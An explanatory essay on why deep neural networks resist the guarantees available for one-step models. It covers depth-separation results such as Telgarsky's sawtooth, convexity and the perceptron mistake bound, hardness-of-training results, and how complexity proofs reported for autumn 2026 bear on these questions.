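# Why deep networks are harder to prove things about than one-step models, and what follows for understanding and verifying them

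## One-step models, deep models and the guarantees asked of them

Machine learning fits a mathematical function to examples. A programmer picks a family of functions with adjustable numbers, called weights, and a training procedure sets the weights so that the outputs match known answers. For some families, mathematicians can prove in advance that the procedure will find the best weights, for example, or that the fitted function will do nearly as well on new examples as on old ones. For deep neural networks, the family behind nearly all current AI systems, most of those proofs fail or give guarantees too weak to use. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) describes classical theory as giving "clean end-to-end guarantees" for simple learning systems, while deep networks train and generalise better than that theory can guarantee or explain.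 Although anyone who trains a network can record every weight and every update, the parts interact in complicated ways, which the paper identifies as the source of the difficulty.

Much of that complication comes from composition, in which a deep network applies one learned transformation to the output of another. A model with only one learned transformation is far easier to reason about.

### One learned step

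Take the task of naming the object in a photograph. A one-step model splits the work in two, and learning enters only at the end. First a person designs a list of measurements of the image x, called features and written φ(x). The model then adds the features up with learned weights:

f(x) = w·φ(x) = w₁φ₁(x) + w₂φ₂(x) + …

With many categories, each category has its own weight vector w, and the model answers with the category that scores highest.

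Engineers designed φ with great care. The most popular method for images, according to Sánchez and colleagues, was the "bag of visual words". A program extracted many small local descriptors from the image, usually SIFT descriptors, which summarise the edges in a patch. It matched each descriptor to the nearest entry in a codebook, which the engineers had built beforehand by clustering a large set of descriptors. The counts of how often each entry was matched made up φ(x). By 2012 the method had grown elaborate. Simonyan, Aytar and colleagues (2012), in *OXFORD_VGG @ ILSVRC 2012*, turned each photograph into a list of 270,000 numbers before any learning from labels.

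A support vector machine, or SVM, typically took such features as input. A linear SVM is a one-step model whose weights are trained to separate the right answers from the wrong ones by a wide margin. Kernel machines belong to the same family. *Scaling Learning Algorithms towards AI* (Bengio and LeCun, 2007) describes them as one layer of fixed functions that compare the input with stored training examples, followed by a weighted sum whose coefficients are the only part learned from the labels.

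The output is linear in the weights, however complicated φ is. Adding two weight vectors adds their outputs, and doubling the weights doubles the output. Many proofs about one-step models rely on this linearity.

### Many learned steps

A deep network learns its features as well. With three layers it has the form

f(x) = W₃ σ(W₂ σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃

where x is the raw list of pixel values, each W is a matrix of learned weights, each b is a list of learned offsets, and σ is a simple fixed function applied to every number separately. The σ matters. Without it the three multiplications would collapse into a single matrix, and depth would add nothing. The common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, σ(z) = max(0, z), which passes positive numbers through unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

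Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, at the University of Toronto, built the network that made the approach famous. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* describes its eight learned layers, which have about 60 million weights. The input was 150,528 numbers, the red, green and blue values of a 224 by 224 image, with no preparation beyond resizing, cropping and subtracting an average. The first five layers were convolutional, meaning each reuses one small set of weights at every position in the image. The last layer took 4,096 numbers from the layer below and computed a weighted sum for each of 1,000 categories. Taken alone, the last layer is a one-step model, but its φ is the output of the seven other learned layers and keeps changing while the last layer trains.

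A one-step model can have more weights than a deep one. Oxford's classifier, with 270,000 features and 1,000 categories, had roughly 270 million learned weights, more than four times as many as the Toronto network. But the deep network's weights multiply one another. With the offsets at zero, doubling every matrix in the three-layer formula makes the output eight times as large. The effect of changing W₁ therefore depends on the current values of W₂ and W₃.

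Other things besides layers can count as steps. A recurrent network reads a sequence by applying the same learned transformation once per item, so a sentence of 100 words takes 100 steps. A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and feeds each token back in as input for the next, so a long answer takes many passes through all its layers, one after another. In an interview with Beyer (2015), *Unsupervised learning, attention, and other mysteries*, Ilya Sutskever, one of the Toronto authors, said that the networks run in parallel for speed but get their power from doing more computation in sequence than shallow models do.

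### Training data, loss, gradient descent and test error

Training data are pairs of inputs and correct answers. The ImageNet contest, an annual competition in object recognition, used about 1.2 million training photographs that people had labelled with 1,000 categories. Theorists usually assume that the training pairs are independent draws from some fixed but unknown distribution, and that future inputs will come from the same one. Most statistical guarantees need that assumption, which often fails outside contests.

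The loss is a number that measures how badly the model does on the training data. The Toronto network turned its 1,000 scores into probabilities, and its loss was the average, over training images, of minus the logarithm of the probability it gave the correct label. An image contributes about 0.7 if its correct label gets probability 0.5, and about 4.6 if it gets 0.01. Once the data are fixed, the loss depends only on the weights, like a landscape with a height for every setting of the weights. This landscape is convex for a one-step model with a standard loss, so every local minimum is a global one, but it is generally not convex for a deep network.

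Gradient descent walks downhill on that landscape. It starts from some setting of the weights, usually random, computes the gradient (the direction in which the loss rises fastest), and takes a small step the other way:

new weights = old weights − η × gradient

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Computing the gradient over a million images for every update would be slow, so practitioners use stochastic gradient descent, which estimates it from a small batch. Krizhevsky and colleagues used 128 images at a time, or more than 9,000 updates for each pass through the data, and their training took five to six days on two graphics processors.

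Test error is the error on examples that were not used in training. ImageNet counted an answer as wrong if the correct label was not among the model's five best guesses, and it held back 150,000 images for testing. The generalisation gap is the difference between error on new data and error on the training data. A model that has memorised its training images can have zero training error and a large gap. With 150,000 independent test images, a measured error of 16% varies by chance by only about a tenth of a percentage point, so a test is enough to measure one finished network's average error on that kind of photograph. Researchers want theorems for what a test cannot provide: a prediction before training, a reason for the result, or a claim about inputs outside the test set.

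### From hand-designed features to deep networks

The one-step model is the older of the two. LeCun, a pioneer of convolutional networks, traces it in his 2007 slides *Who is afraid of non-convex loss functions?* to the perceptron of 1957, which had a fixed or random first layer and a trainable second one. In the mid-1980s backpropagation, a method for computing gradients through several layers, made it possible to train both layers, but many researchers disliked that training had no guarantee of converging. Kernel machines, introduced in 1992, returned to a first layer that needed no such training.

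Convexity became a mark of quality. LeCun joked that the field's main conference was suffering from an "acute convexivitis epidemic" and complained that learning theory had essentially never moved beyond convex models. The usual practice at the time was to design clever features by hand for each task, then give them to a standard learner such as an SVM. Bengio and LeCun called this "defeatism". They granted that it gave quick results with little labelled data, but objected that people had to repeat the design work for every new task.

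Another experiment in LeCun's slides helps to locate the weakness. After training on 291,600 images of objects in cluttered scenes, an SVM with a standard kernel got 43.3% of the test images wrong, and a convolutional network got 7.8% wrong. When LeCun replaced the network's last layer with an SVM trained on the features from the layers below, the error fell to 5.9%. So the SVM, with its convex loss, worked well as a last step. On its own it had lacked good features, which here came from the network's lower layers, the part of the system without a guarantee.

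The 2012 ImageNet contest convinced most of the field that deep networks worked better in practice. In the official results (ImageNet, 2012), Toronto's deep network had an error of 16.4% using only the supplied data and 15.3% with extra training images, while the best entry built on hand-designed features had 26.2%. Making the older method larger looked unlikely to close the gap. Simonyan and colleagues compared their own error of 27.3% with the 27.1% of a rival team that used about a million features per image, and concluded that the approach had saturated.

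Theory had not caught up three years later. Sutskever's *A Brief Overview of Deep Learning* (2015), a guest post on the blog of Caltech machine-learning professor Yisong Yue, argued that conventional statistical models learn simple patterns or clusters, whereas deep networks "learn computation", massively parallel and with a modest number of steps. Modest then meant 10 to 20 layers. The argument that so few could be enough came from biology. A human neuron fires at most about 100 times a second, and people recognise a face in a tenth of a second, so about ten sequential steps must be enough to recognise a face. Sutskever called this a plausible hypothesis rather than a scientific fact, since real neurons may be more powerful than artificial ones. Even if it is right, it shows only that good weights exist, not that training can find them.

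Sutskever was blunter about this in a 2015 podcast, which Interconnects' *Ilya on deep learning in 2015* transcribes. He said that the training objective is very non-convex and comes with "no mathematical guarantees whatsoever", and that the method succeeds even though no theorem shows it should. He also described a case that shows how fragile this success can look. In the early 2000s researchers widely believed that nobody could train a network with ten hidden layers, and their experiments supported that belief. The experiments failed because the random starting weights were scaled badly. If each layer halves the signal, ten layers shrink it about a thousandfold, which leaves almost no signal for gradient descent to use. The same mistake does less harm in a shallow network because the signal passes through fewer layers.

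Sutskever's guess at an explanation was that training first picks up easy correlations in the data and builds from them towards harder ones. He supported this with a small experiment on parity, the task of deciding whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. In this task, no weighted sum of the bits correlates with the answer. He could train a network on 25 bits and on 29, but never on 31. The experiment is suggestive but far from a proof, and it indicates that any proof will probably need an assumption about the data as well as about the network.

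### What a guarantee can be about

A guarantee is a proved statement with its assumptions attached. Those that people want from a learning system answer four different questions:

1. Can the model represent a good solution, for some setting of its weights and at a reasonable size?
2. Does training find such a setting?
3. Does low error on the training data carry over to new data?
4. Does the trained model behave acceptably on every input in some stated range?

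An exact identity ties the first three together. Telgarsky (2021), in *Deep learning theory lecture notes*, organises the subject around it. Let f be the model that training produced and g any reference model of the same family, and write train( ) and test( ) for error on the training data and expected error on new data. Then

test(f) = [test(f) − train(f)] + [train(f) − train(g)] + [train(g) − test(g)] + test(g)

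Everything except test(f) cancels on the right, so the equation holds without assumptions. The last term, which concerns representation, is small if the family contains a good model. The term train(f) − train(g) measures how far training fell short of the reference. The other two terms are the generalisation gaps of the trained model and the reference. The reference's gap is easy to control because g does not depend on the particular training examples. Bounding every term gives an end-to-end guarantee, which is often possible for one-step models. For deep networks, the assumptions used to bound one term often make another term harder to bound. For instance, a proof may assume a network so large that training becomes easy to analyse, but the usual bounds on the generalisation gap are useless at that size.

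The identity does not cover a model's behaviour across a range of inputs, because test error is an average. A classifier can be right on 99.9% of photographs and still change its answer when someone alters a few pixels in one of them.

A theorem about a training method covers every network the method might produce from data of a given kind, and it holds before any training is done. A certificate applies to one trained network with fixed weights, however those weights were found. Suppose a one-step model works directly on pixels, so that φ(x) = x, and each pixel may change by at most ε. The score w·x can then change by at most ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + …), and some allowed change reaches that limit exactly. To check that the winning category stays ahead of another, one computes the same limit using the difference between their weights and compares it with the winner's lead. This gives a complete certificate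 that a computer can check immediately. Hand-designed features make the check harder because one must first work out how far φ(x) can move, and in a deep network the same problem arises at every layer.

Guarantees can also be worst-case, holding for every allowed input, dataset or network, or average-case, holding on average over a stated distribution. Confusing the two makes deep learning look more paradoxical than it is. Sutskever's overview notes that finding the best network with just three hidden units is NP-hard for a certain family of datasets, meaning that no known algorithm solves all such cases efficiently, but that gradient descent "just solves it in practice". Both can be true because the hardness result concerns datasets built to be difficult, which don't include photographs. Simon and colleagues conclude that theory should put accurate average-case predictions ahead of rigorous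 worst-case bounds. Such predictions suit someone who wants to know how well the next network will perform, but they are much less useful to someone who must rule out a single disastrous output, because a network can perform very well on average and still produce one.

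## What composing steps lets a network represent

*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) treats what a model can represent as a question for approximation theory, which leaves training aside. The best-known theorem in that field is that a shallow network can approximate almost anything if it is wide enough, so the argument for depth is that it can make networks smaller. A deep network can compute some functions with a thousand units that a shallow one cannot match with a million, but this compactness also makes deep networks hard to analyse.

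### One hidden layer is enough in principle

A hidden layer is one whose outputs feed another layer. A network with a single hidden layer has two learned steps and the form

f(x) = a₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + aₘσ(wₘ·x + bₘ)

Each term is a unit, and m is the width. Hornik, Stinchcombe and White proved in 1989 that such networks are universal approximators. By Telgarsky's definition, this means that for every continuous function g on a closed, bounded region and every error ε > 0, some network in the family stays within ε of g throughout the region. The theorem sets no limit on the width.

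A single hidden layer of switches, units that output 0 below some point and 1 above it, can approximate any function g on the interval from 0 to 1 that never changes faster than ρ per unit of x. If the switches are ε/ρ apart and each adds the change in g since the previous one, starting from g(0), their sum is a staircase that equals g at every switch and differs from it by at most ε in between. About ρ/ε switches are therefore enough. For a function with slopes up to 5, about 500 switches are enough to keep the error within 0.01.

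With more inputs, the steps become boxes, and the number of boxes grows exponentially. Ten divisions per input make 1,000 boxes for three inputs and ten billion for ten. Hornik and colleagues avoided boxes by using the fact that the product of two cosines is a sum of cosines. Multiplying networks of cosine units therefore gives another network of cosine units, and a classical theorem about families with this property completes the proof. But Telgarsky notes that if all we know about g is a limit on its slope, the size of the approximating family still has to grow exponentially with the number of inputs.

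Telgarsky also proves that kernel machines with a suitable fixed kernel are universal approximators. Universality therefore doesn't distinguish deep networks from one-step models, and a useful comparison has to count units.

### The sawtooth

Telgarsky's example of what depth buys starts from the tent map, which takes two ReLU units:

T(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 1/2)

T(x) rises in a straight line from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1/2, then falls in a straight line back to 0 at x = 1, so its graph is a single tent. In effect, T folds the interval from 0 to 1 in half and stretches it back to full length. Applying a second copy of T to the output gives two tents, because the first copy's output covers the whole interval once as it rises and again as it falls. Each further copy doubles the number of tents, so after k copies the graph is a sawtooth with 2ᵏ straight pieces.

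In a shallow network with a single input, each ReLU unit's output bends at one point, and a weighted sum of units can bend only where one of them does. A graph with 1,024 linear pieces has 1,023 bends, so a network with one hidden layer needs at least 1,023 units to represent it.

| Copies of T | Units in the deep network | Straight pieces | Units needed in one hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 | at least 3 |
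| 5 | 10 | 32 | at least 31 |
| 10 | 20 | 1,024 | at least 1,023 |
| 20 | 40 | 1,048,576 | at least 1,048,575 |

Two rules account for the difference. Write N(f) for the number of straight pieces in the graph of f. Then

N(f + g) ≤ N(f) + N(g)

N(f(g(x))) ≤ N(f) × N(g)

Adding two piecewise linear functions produces at most as many pieces as the two have in total. Composing them can multiply the counts, because the inner function's output on each of its pieces can range over all the pieces of the outer function. By applying these rules layer by layer, Telgarsky shows that a network with one input and m units in total across L layers has at most (2m/L)ᴸ linear pieces. This bound grows polynomially with the average width, m/L, but exponentially with the depth.

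Counting pieces shows only that a small shallow network cannot reproduce the sawtooth exactly. Telgarsky proved in papers of 2015 and 2016 that such a network cannot closely approximate it either. In the lecture notes' version of the theorem, for any L ≥ 2, a network with 3L² + 6 units and 2L² + 4 layers can represent the sawtooth formed by composing the tent map L² + 2 times, but every ReLU network with at most L layers and 2ᴸ units has an average error of at least 1/32 over the interval. With L = 20, the deep network has 1,206 units, and no network with 20 layers and a million units can get its average error below 1/32. That error is not negligible, since the constant function 1/2 has an average error of only 1/4.

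The proof works by counting the triangles between the sawtooth and a horizontal line at height 1/2. These triangles are equal in size and lie alternately above and below the line. The smaller network has at most a quarter as many pieces as the sawtooth, so it crosses the line far less often. It therefore stays on the opposite side of the line from the sawtooth across the full width of many triangles, and the error is at least the total area of those triangles.

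The sawtooth is useful for approximating other functions. Subtracting T(x)/4, T(T(x))/16 and so on from x gives x², with an error of at most 1/4ᵏ⁺¹ after k terms. Nine terms bring the error below one millionth using about 36 units, whereas a network with one hidden layer needs more than 350. Each further decimal digit of accuracy takes one or two more copies of T in the deep network but makes the shallow one more than three times as large. Squares can be combined into products, since ab = ((a + b)² − a² − b²)/2, and products into polynomials. However, in the constructions Telgarsky describes for general smooth functions, the width still grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

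### Two layers against three

Telgarsky's deep network has hundreds of layers and one input, but when there are many inputs, a single extra layer can greatly reduce the number of units needed. In *The Power of Depth for Feedforward Neural Networks* (2016), Ronen Eldan and Ohad Shamir constructed a function of d inputs that depends only on the input vector's distance from the origin. A network with three learned layers can approximate it with a number of units bounded by a fixed power of d, while a network with two needs a number exponential in d to get the error below a fixed constant.

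A three-layer network can compute the function in two steps. The first hidden layer squares each input, which gives the squared distance when summed, and the second applies a function to that sum. A network with a single hidden layer can only add up units that each vary in one direction. To represent a function that depends only on distance, it needs units pointing in nearly every direction, and the number of distinct directions grows exponentially with the input dimension d. The theorem concerns average error over a distribution of inputs that Eldan and Shamir chose to make the proof work, so it does not show that networks need a third layer to process photographs.

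### Why counting cases fails

For any given input, each ReLU unit is either off (its output is zero) or on. Once we fix which units are on, the whole network becomes a single linear formula, as easy to check as a one-step model. An obvious way to prove something about a ReLU network is therefore to check each on/off pattern separately, and verification programs that split the problem into cases do a refined version of this.

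Composition can make it impractical to check every pattern. A sawtooth network with 200 units has 2¹⁰⁰ patterns that occur, about 10³⁰. A computer checking a billion of them per second would need about 40 trillion years. The sawtooth has a shortcut. Telgarsky proves that composing k copies of T gives the same result as multiplying x by 2ᵏ⁻¹, dropping the whole-number part and applying T once. That formula exists because every layer does the same simple thing, and training supplies no such formula for the networks it produces.

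In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019), Boris Hanin and David Rolnick argued that ordinary networks have far fewer pieces than the maximum. They proved that, under mild assumptions, the average number of pieces along a line through the input space of a network with random starting weights grows only in proportion to the number of units, whatever the depth. For 2,000 units in 20 layers, the upper limit from Telgarsky's formula is about 10⁴⁶, while their result puts the typical count in the thousands, as for a shallow network of the same size. In their experiments, the counts also stayed modest during training.

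The doubling is fragile, which helps explain the result. It happens only if the output of every piece of the inner function spans all the pieces of the outer one. Halving the tent's two output weights, to 1 and −2, lowers its peak to 1/2. A second copy then leaves the output of the first unchanged, so ten copies in a row have two pieces instead of 1,024, although the architecture is the same.

This result is of limited help in analyzing networks because the modest count applies along a line. Over the full input space, the corresponding bound is roughly the number of units raised to the power of the number of inputs, which is still too large to be useful for images. The bound is also an average over random weights, so a particular trained network could have many more pieces. If typical networks don't use the extra pieces that depth allows, those pieces cannot be why deep networks work well.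 Telgarsky acknowledges that gradient descent is unlikely to find networks like the sawtooth, and leaves open what justifies the depths used in practice.

### The threshold-circuit barrier

A more convincing theory would show that each added layer matters. For example, it might identify functions of d inputs that a network with some fixed number of layers can compute with polynomially many units (at most a fixed power of d), but a four-layer network cannot. The sawtooth is not such a function, because between two fixed depths it saves only a polynomial factor in units. Gal Vardi and Ohad Shamir (2020) explained in *Neural Networks with Small Weights and Depth-Separation Barriers* why nobody had proved a separation beyond that between two layers and three.

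Their explanation relies on threshold circuits. A threshold gate computes a weighted sum of its input bits and outputs 1 if the sum reaches a set level and 0 otherwise. A circuit of such gates is a neural network with threshold gates in place of ReLUs. Complexity theorists, who study how much computation problems require, had tried for decades to prove that threshold circuits of one constant depth cannot do the work of deeper ones, and had succeeded only at the smallest depths.

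If a network's weights are of moderate size, threshold gates can carry out its arithmetic with a constant number of extra layers. It was unclear whether this also held for networks that rely on very large weights. Vardi and Shamir proved that networks gain little from such weights. If a network of constant depth k and polynomial size can approximate a polynomially bounded function, then so can a network of depth 3k + 3 with polynomial size and polynomially bounded weights. So proving that depth matters for networks beyond depth four would also settle open questions about threshold circuits.

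Another obstacle is the "natural proofs" barrier, which Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich identified in the 1990s. Many methods for proving that small circuits cannot compute a function also yield a fast test that distinguishes hard functions from easy ones. Such a test would break pseudorandom functions that cryptographers believe small threshold circuits can compute. If the cryptographers are right, those methods cannot prove that a function is too hard for small threshold circuits.

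### What the proofs of autumn 2026 changed

Between October and December 2026, AI systems settled many of the best-known questions in complexity theory. On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that solve 372 open problems. Complexity theorist Lance Fortnow judged that, if the proofs held up, the field had advanced more in a day than in the previous three decades. But he added in *Open No More* (2026) that none of the results brought a solution to P versus NP any closer.

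Fortnow's index of the release, *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), lists 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science, but none of their titles mentions a lower bound for threshold circuits. The closest are a stronger bound for depth-three circuits and a result on how sensitive a polynomial threshold function, a single generalised threshold gate, is to changes in its input bits. Fortnow's post also describes a new pseudorandom generator against constant-depth circuits with AND, OR and parity gates. Threshold circuits can simulate those circuits but not vice versa, so a limit on what those circuits can do doesn't imply a limit on threshold circuits.

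The most famous lower bound came on 23 November, when Anthropic and then OpenAI proved Valiant's conjecture that VP ≠ VNP. It concerns the permanent, a polynomial in the entries of a matrix that has the same terms as the determinant but with every sign positive. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that Anthropic's proof shows that an algebraic circuit for the permanent of an n by n matrix needs at least exp(c·(log n)^(4/3)) gates for some constant c > 0, which grows faster than any polynomial but slower than an exponential. Algebraic circuits can only add and multiply, while a threshold gate compares two numbers and a ReLU compares its input with zero, so the bound does not settle what circuits with comparisons can do.

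Two results followed a day later that come closer to neural networks in different ways. One concerns linear circuits, in which each gate forms a weighted sum of two values already available (Maier, 2026, *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*). Such a circuit is a deep network without the σ. It is equivalent to a single matrix, but composition still saves work. Multiplying N numbers by the Fourier transform matrix in one step takes about N² operations, while the fast Fourier transform of 1965 takes about N log N. OpenAI proved that the minimum is N·(log N)^(1/2), up to tiny extra powers of the logarithm (Aaronson, 2026, *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*), so theorists know almost exactly how much composition can save in this linear case.

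The other result, in OpenAI's paper on matrix multiplication, concerns deciding whether all the items in a list are different. Go Check Yourself (2026), in *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge*, supplied a computer-checked link from the OpenAI paper's model to Boolean circuits, which work on bits and can therefore make comparisons. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*, gives the bound for a list of n items as n times a power of log n. This is only slightly more than linear, whereas the depth separations that Vardi and Shamir discuss need a bound larger than every polynomial.

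None of these results removes the barrier for threshold circuits, but they make it look less permanent. The barrier seemed strong partly because attempts to prove circuit lower bounds had failed for so long, and that record is weaker evidence of difficulty now that VP ≠ VNP has been proved. Aaronson also points out that both proofs end in diagonalisation, an old technique that builds a function disagreeing with every small circuit on some input, which should let them avoid the natural-proofs barrier. It is still an open question whether a similar argument works for gates that compare values.

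### Why real tasks might suit deep networks

A separation theorem shows that some function needs depth, but gives no reason to expect that recognising faces or translating sentences does. Hoang and Guerraoui (2018), in *Deep Learning Works in Practice. But Does it Work in Theory?*, conjectured that real data require depth because the shortest programs that generate them take many steps that no amount of parallel hardware can shorten. They drew support from the widely held belief that P ≠ NC, meaning that some problems with fast sequential solutions have no drastically faster parallel ones. If P equalled NC, they argued, about 30 layers should be enough for inputs of up to a billion bits, since the base-2 logarithm of a billion is about 30. Yet networks with over 1,200 layers were still improving. This evidence is weak because NC allows depth to grow as any fixed power of the logarithm, and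 30² is already 900. Extra layers may also help by making training easier, even if the task doesn't require them.

Tomaso Poggio and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Theory of Deep Learning Must Include Compositional Sparsity* that every function a computer can evaluate efficiently is a composition of simple functions, each depending on only a few inputs. The core of the argument is standard. A program that runs in polynomial time on inputs of a given length can be converted into a circuit of polynomially many two-input gates. A few ReLU units can compute each gate (AND, for example, is ReLU(a + b − 1) when a and b are bits), so a deep network of polynomial size can compute the function to any fixed precision.

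This can keep the number of boxes from exploding. Suppose a function combines eight inputs in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until one output remains. It has seven parts with two inputs each. At ten divisions per input, the parts need 700 boxes in total, while a method that ignores the structure needs 100 million. The reduction depends on the parts being smooth enough that errors in one do not grow sharply in the next.

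The claim covers too much to explain learning. Encryption functions are also efficient to compute, so they too are compositions of simple parts, but no efficient method can learn a secure cipher from examples. Poggio and colleagues list learnability and optimisation among the open questions. The 31-bit parity task is a small example of the same problem. The parity of two bits a and b is T((a + b)/2), where T is the tent map, and a tree of 30 such parts computes the parity of all 31 bits with about 60 units in five hidden layers. Suitable weights are easy to write down by hand, but Sutskever's training runs never found any that worked.

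## Why training is guaranteed to succeed for one step and not for several

Sutskever's parity runs failed even though good weights existed, so guaranteeing that training finds good weights requires a separate proof. Such a proof exists for one-step models, but it depends on the shape of the loss, and adding one more learned weight is enough to destroy that shape.

### Convexity

A loss L is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. For any weight settings u and v and any t between 0 and 1,

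L(tu + (1 − t)v) ≤ tL(u) + (1 − t)L(v)

Convexity rules out bad local minima. Suppose training stops at weights u, but other weights v have a lower loss. The straight line from L(u) to L(v) slopes downwards, and the loss between u and v lies on or below it. The loss therefore falls as soon as the weights move from u towards v, so u is not a local minimum.

For a one-step model, the least-squares loss on each example is (w·φ(x) − y)². As w moves along a straight line, w·φ(x) changes at a constant rate, so the loss traces an upward-opening parabola or stays constant. Logistic regression, with labels y of +1 or −1, uses the loss log(1 + exp(−y w·φ(x))). Its curvature along a line is p(1 − p) times the squared rate of change of the score w·φ(x), where p is the predicted probability, so it is never negative. Both losses are therefore convex on each example, and since an average of convex functions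 is convex, so is the loss over all the data.

Convexity also gives a speed. If the curvature is at most β in every direction and the learning rate η is at most 1/β, then after t steps of gradient descent

L(wₜ) ≤ L(v) + ‖w₀ − v‖²/(2ηt)

for every setting v one cares to compare with. With η = 0.1 and a start at distance 10 from v, 50,000 steps bring the loss to within 0.01 of v's, or below it. The number of weights does not appear in the bound.

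### The perceptron's mistake bound

Albert Novikoff proved an older guarantee for the perceptron in 1962. The perceptron predicts the sign of w·φ(x), and changes w only when the prediction is wrong, by adding yφ(x) to it. Suppose that no feature vector is longer than R, and that some weight vector u of length 1 classifies every example correctly with a margin of at least γ, meaning y u·φ(x) ≥ γ. Starting from w = 0, the perceptron then makes at most (R/γ)² mistakes.

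The proof bounds the length of w from below and above. Each mistake adds at least γ to u·w, so after M mistakes the length of w is at least Mγ. Each mistake also adds at most R² to the squared length of w, because the perceptron only updates when w points the wrong way for that example. The length is therefore at most R√M. Together, these bounds give Mγ ≤ R√M, so M ≤ (R/γ)².

With R = 10 and γ = 0.5, the limit is 400 mistakes, whether the model has 20 features or 270,000, and whether it trains on a thousand examples or a billion. The bound holds only if a suitable u exists. No such u exists for the parity of raw bits, so the perceptron keeps making mistakes forever.

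### One more weight

The smallest model with two learned steps is f(x) = w₂w₁x. If the target is a line of slope 1, the loss is (w₂w₁ − 1)². This loss is zero at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) but 1 at their midpoint (0, 0), where a convex loss could not be above zero.

The gradient at the origin is zero, so gradient descent started there never moves. The origin is a saddle because the loss falls if the weights move away from it with equal signs and rises if they move away with opposite signs. Every other point with zero gradient satisfies w₂w₁ = 1 and is a perfect solution. This model therefore has no bad local minima, and gradient descent from a random start almost surely avoids getting stuck.

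Gradient descent can still be very slow. The table shows roughly how many steps it takes to reach a slope of 1/2 when every weight starts at 0.001 and η = 0.01.

| Learned weights multiplied together | Steps |
|---|---|
| 1 | 35 |
| 2 | 350 |
| 3 | 50,000 |
| 4 | 25 million |

Each weight's gradient contains the product of all the other weights, so when all the weights are small, the gradient is tiny and training starts slowly. Starting the weights near 1 removes this delay. The early ten-layer experiments failed for the same reason.

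### Hardness in the worst case

A non-convex problem can be easy, as the two-weight one is. To show that training is hard, one has to rule out every efficient method, not only gradient descent. In *Training a 3-Node Neural Network Is NP-Complete*, Blum and Rivest (1988) considered a network of three threshold units, where two receive the inputs and the third combines their outputs. They proved that deciding whether any weights fit a given set of labelled examples is NP-complete, so a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. For a single threshold unit, linear programming can decide this in polynomial time.

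Their proof relies on a puzzle called set splitting. Given a collection of subsets, the player must divide the elements into two groups so that no subset falls entirely within one group. Blum and Rivest turned each element into an example that the network must reject. They turned each subset into an example that the network must accept, whose input vector is the sum of the vectors for the subset's elements. The two hidden units make two straight cuts through the input space, and at least one cut must reject each element. If one cut rejected every element of a subset, it would also reject their sum, because the cut is linear. Finding weights that classify every example correctly therefore solves the puzzle.

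Here an adversary picks the examples. In later results the inputs are drawn at random from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, and the adversary picks only the network that labels them. *On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2024) shows that even one hidden layer of ReLUs is hard to learn from slightly noisy labels if a problem called continuous learning with errors is hard. That assumption is based on the difficulty of finding a nearly shortest vector in a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions.

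*On the Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Single Periodic Neurons* (2021) studies a closely related family of functions, waves that oscillate along one secret direction and are constant in every other. A layer of ReLUs can approximate such a wave. But a slightly wrong guess at the direction produces outputs almost uncorrelated with the labels, so a learner can't tell that it is close. *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion without noise in the labels, for networks with a second hidden layer. It assumes that learning with rounding, a relative of the lattice problem, is hard. An earlier proof for two hidden layers relies on local pseudorandom generators, which stretch a short random string into a longer one that looks random, even though each output bit depends on only a few input bits.

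Some lower bounds need no assumption, but they cover fewer algorithms. A statistical-query algorithm sees only approximate averages over the data, never single examples, and theorists have proved that no efficient algorithm of this type can learn one-hidden-layer networks on Gaussian inputs. These theorems do not strictly cover stochastic gradient descent because, as the periodic-neurons paper points out, it can inspect individual samples. Parity shows how much this difference can matter. No efficient statistical-query algorithm can learn it, but Gaussian elimination, a standard method for solving linear equations, recovers the rule from slightly more noise-free examples than there are bits.

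### Which assumptions survived autumn 2026

The complexity results of autumn 2026 removed one assumption that researchers had used for networks and left the others standing.

| Learning problem | Its hardness rests on | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting three threshold units to chosen examples | P ≠ NP | Unproved, widely believed |
| Running-time bounds for fitting small ReLU networks | Gap version of the exponential time hypothesis | Refuted |
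| One hidden layer, statistical queries only | No assumption | Proved |
| Two hidden layers, Gaussian inputs | Local pseudorandom generators | Unproved, not refuted |
| Two hidden layers, exact labels | Learning with rounding | Unproved, not refuted |
| One hidden layer, noisy labels | Continuous learning with errors | Unproved, not refuted |

The exponential time hypothesis held that every algorithm for 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula built from three-variable clauses can be true, needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case for n variables and some constant c > 0. In October OpenAI refuted it with an algorithm that takes about 2^(n·log log n/√(log n)) steps, ignoring constants in the exponent, and Anthropic followed with its own proof. A month later, Cook (2026) reported a simpler refutation in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

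In *Tight Hardness Results for Training Depth-2 ReLU Networks* (2020), Surbhi Goel and colleagues derived running-time bounds from a stronger form of the hypothesis. Those bounds have lost their support but may still be true because, as Fortnow remarks in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the failure of the hypothesis does not make its consequences false. The 2020 paper also proves that fitting even a single ReLU as well as possible is NP-hard, and that proof does not use the hypothesis.

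The new algorithm doesn't help anyone train a network either. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store. It also takes longer than polynomial time, so it doesn't contradict the other assumptions in the table, which only rule out polynomial-time methods. P ≠ NP is still open, although the autumn's proof that VP ≠ VNP settled what Aaronson calls a "warmup" for it.

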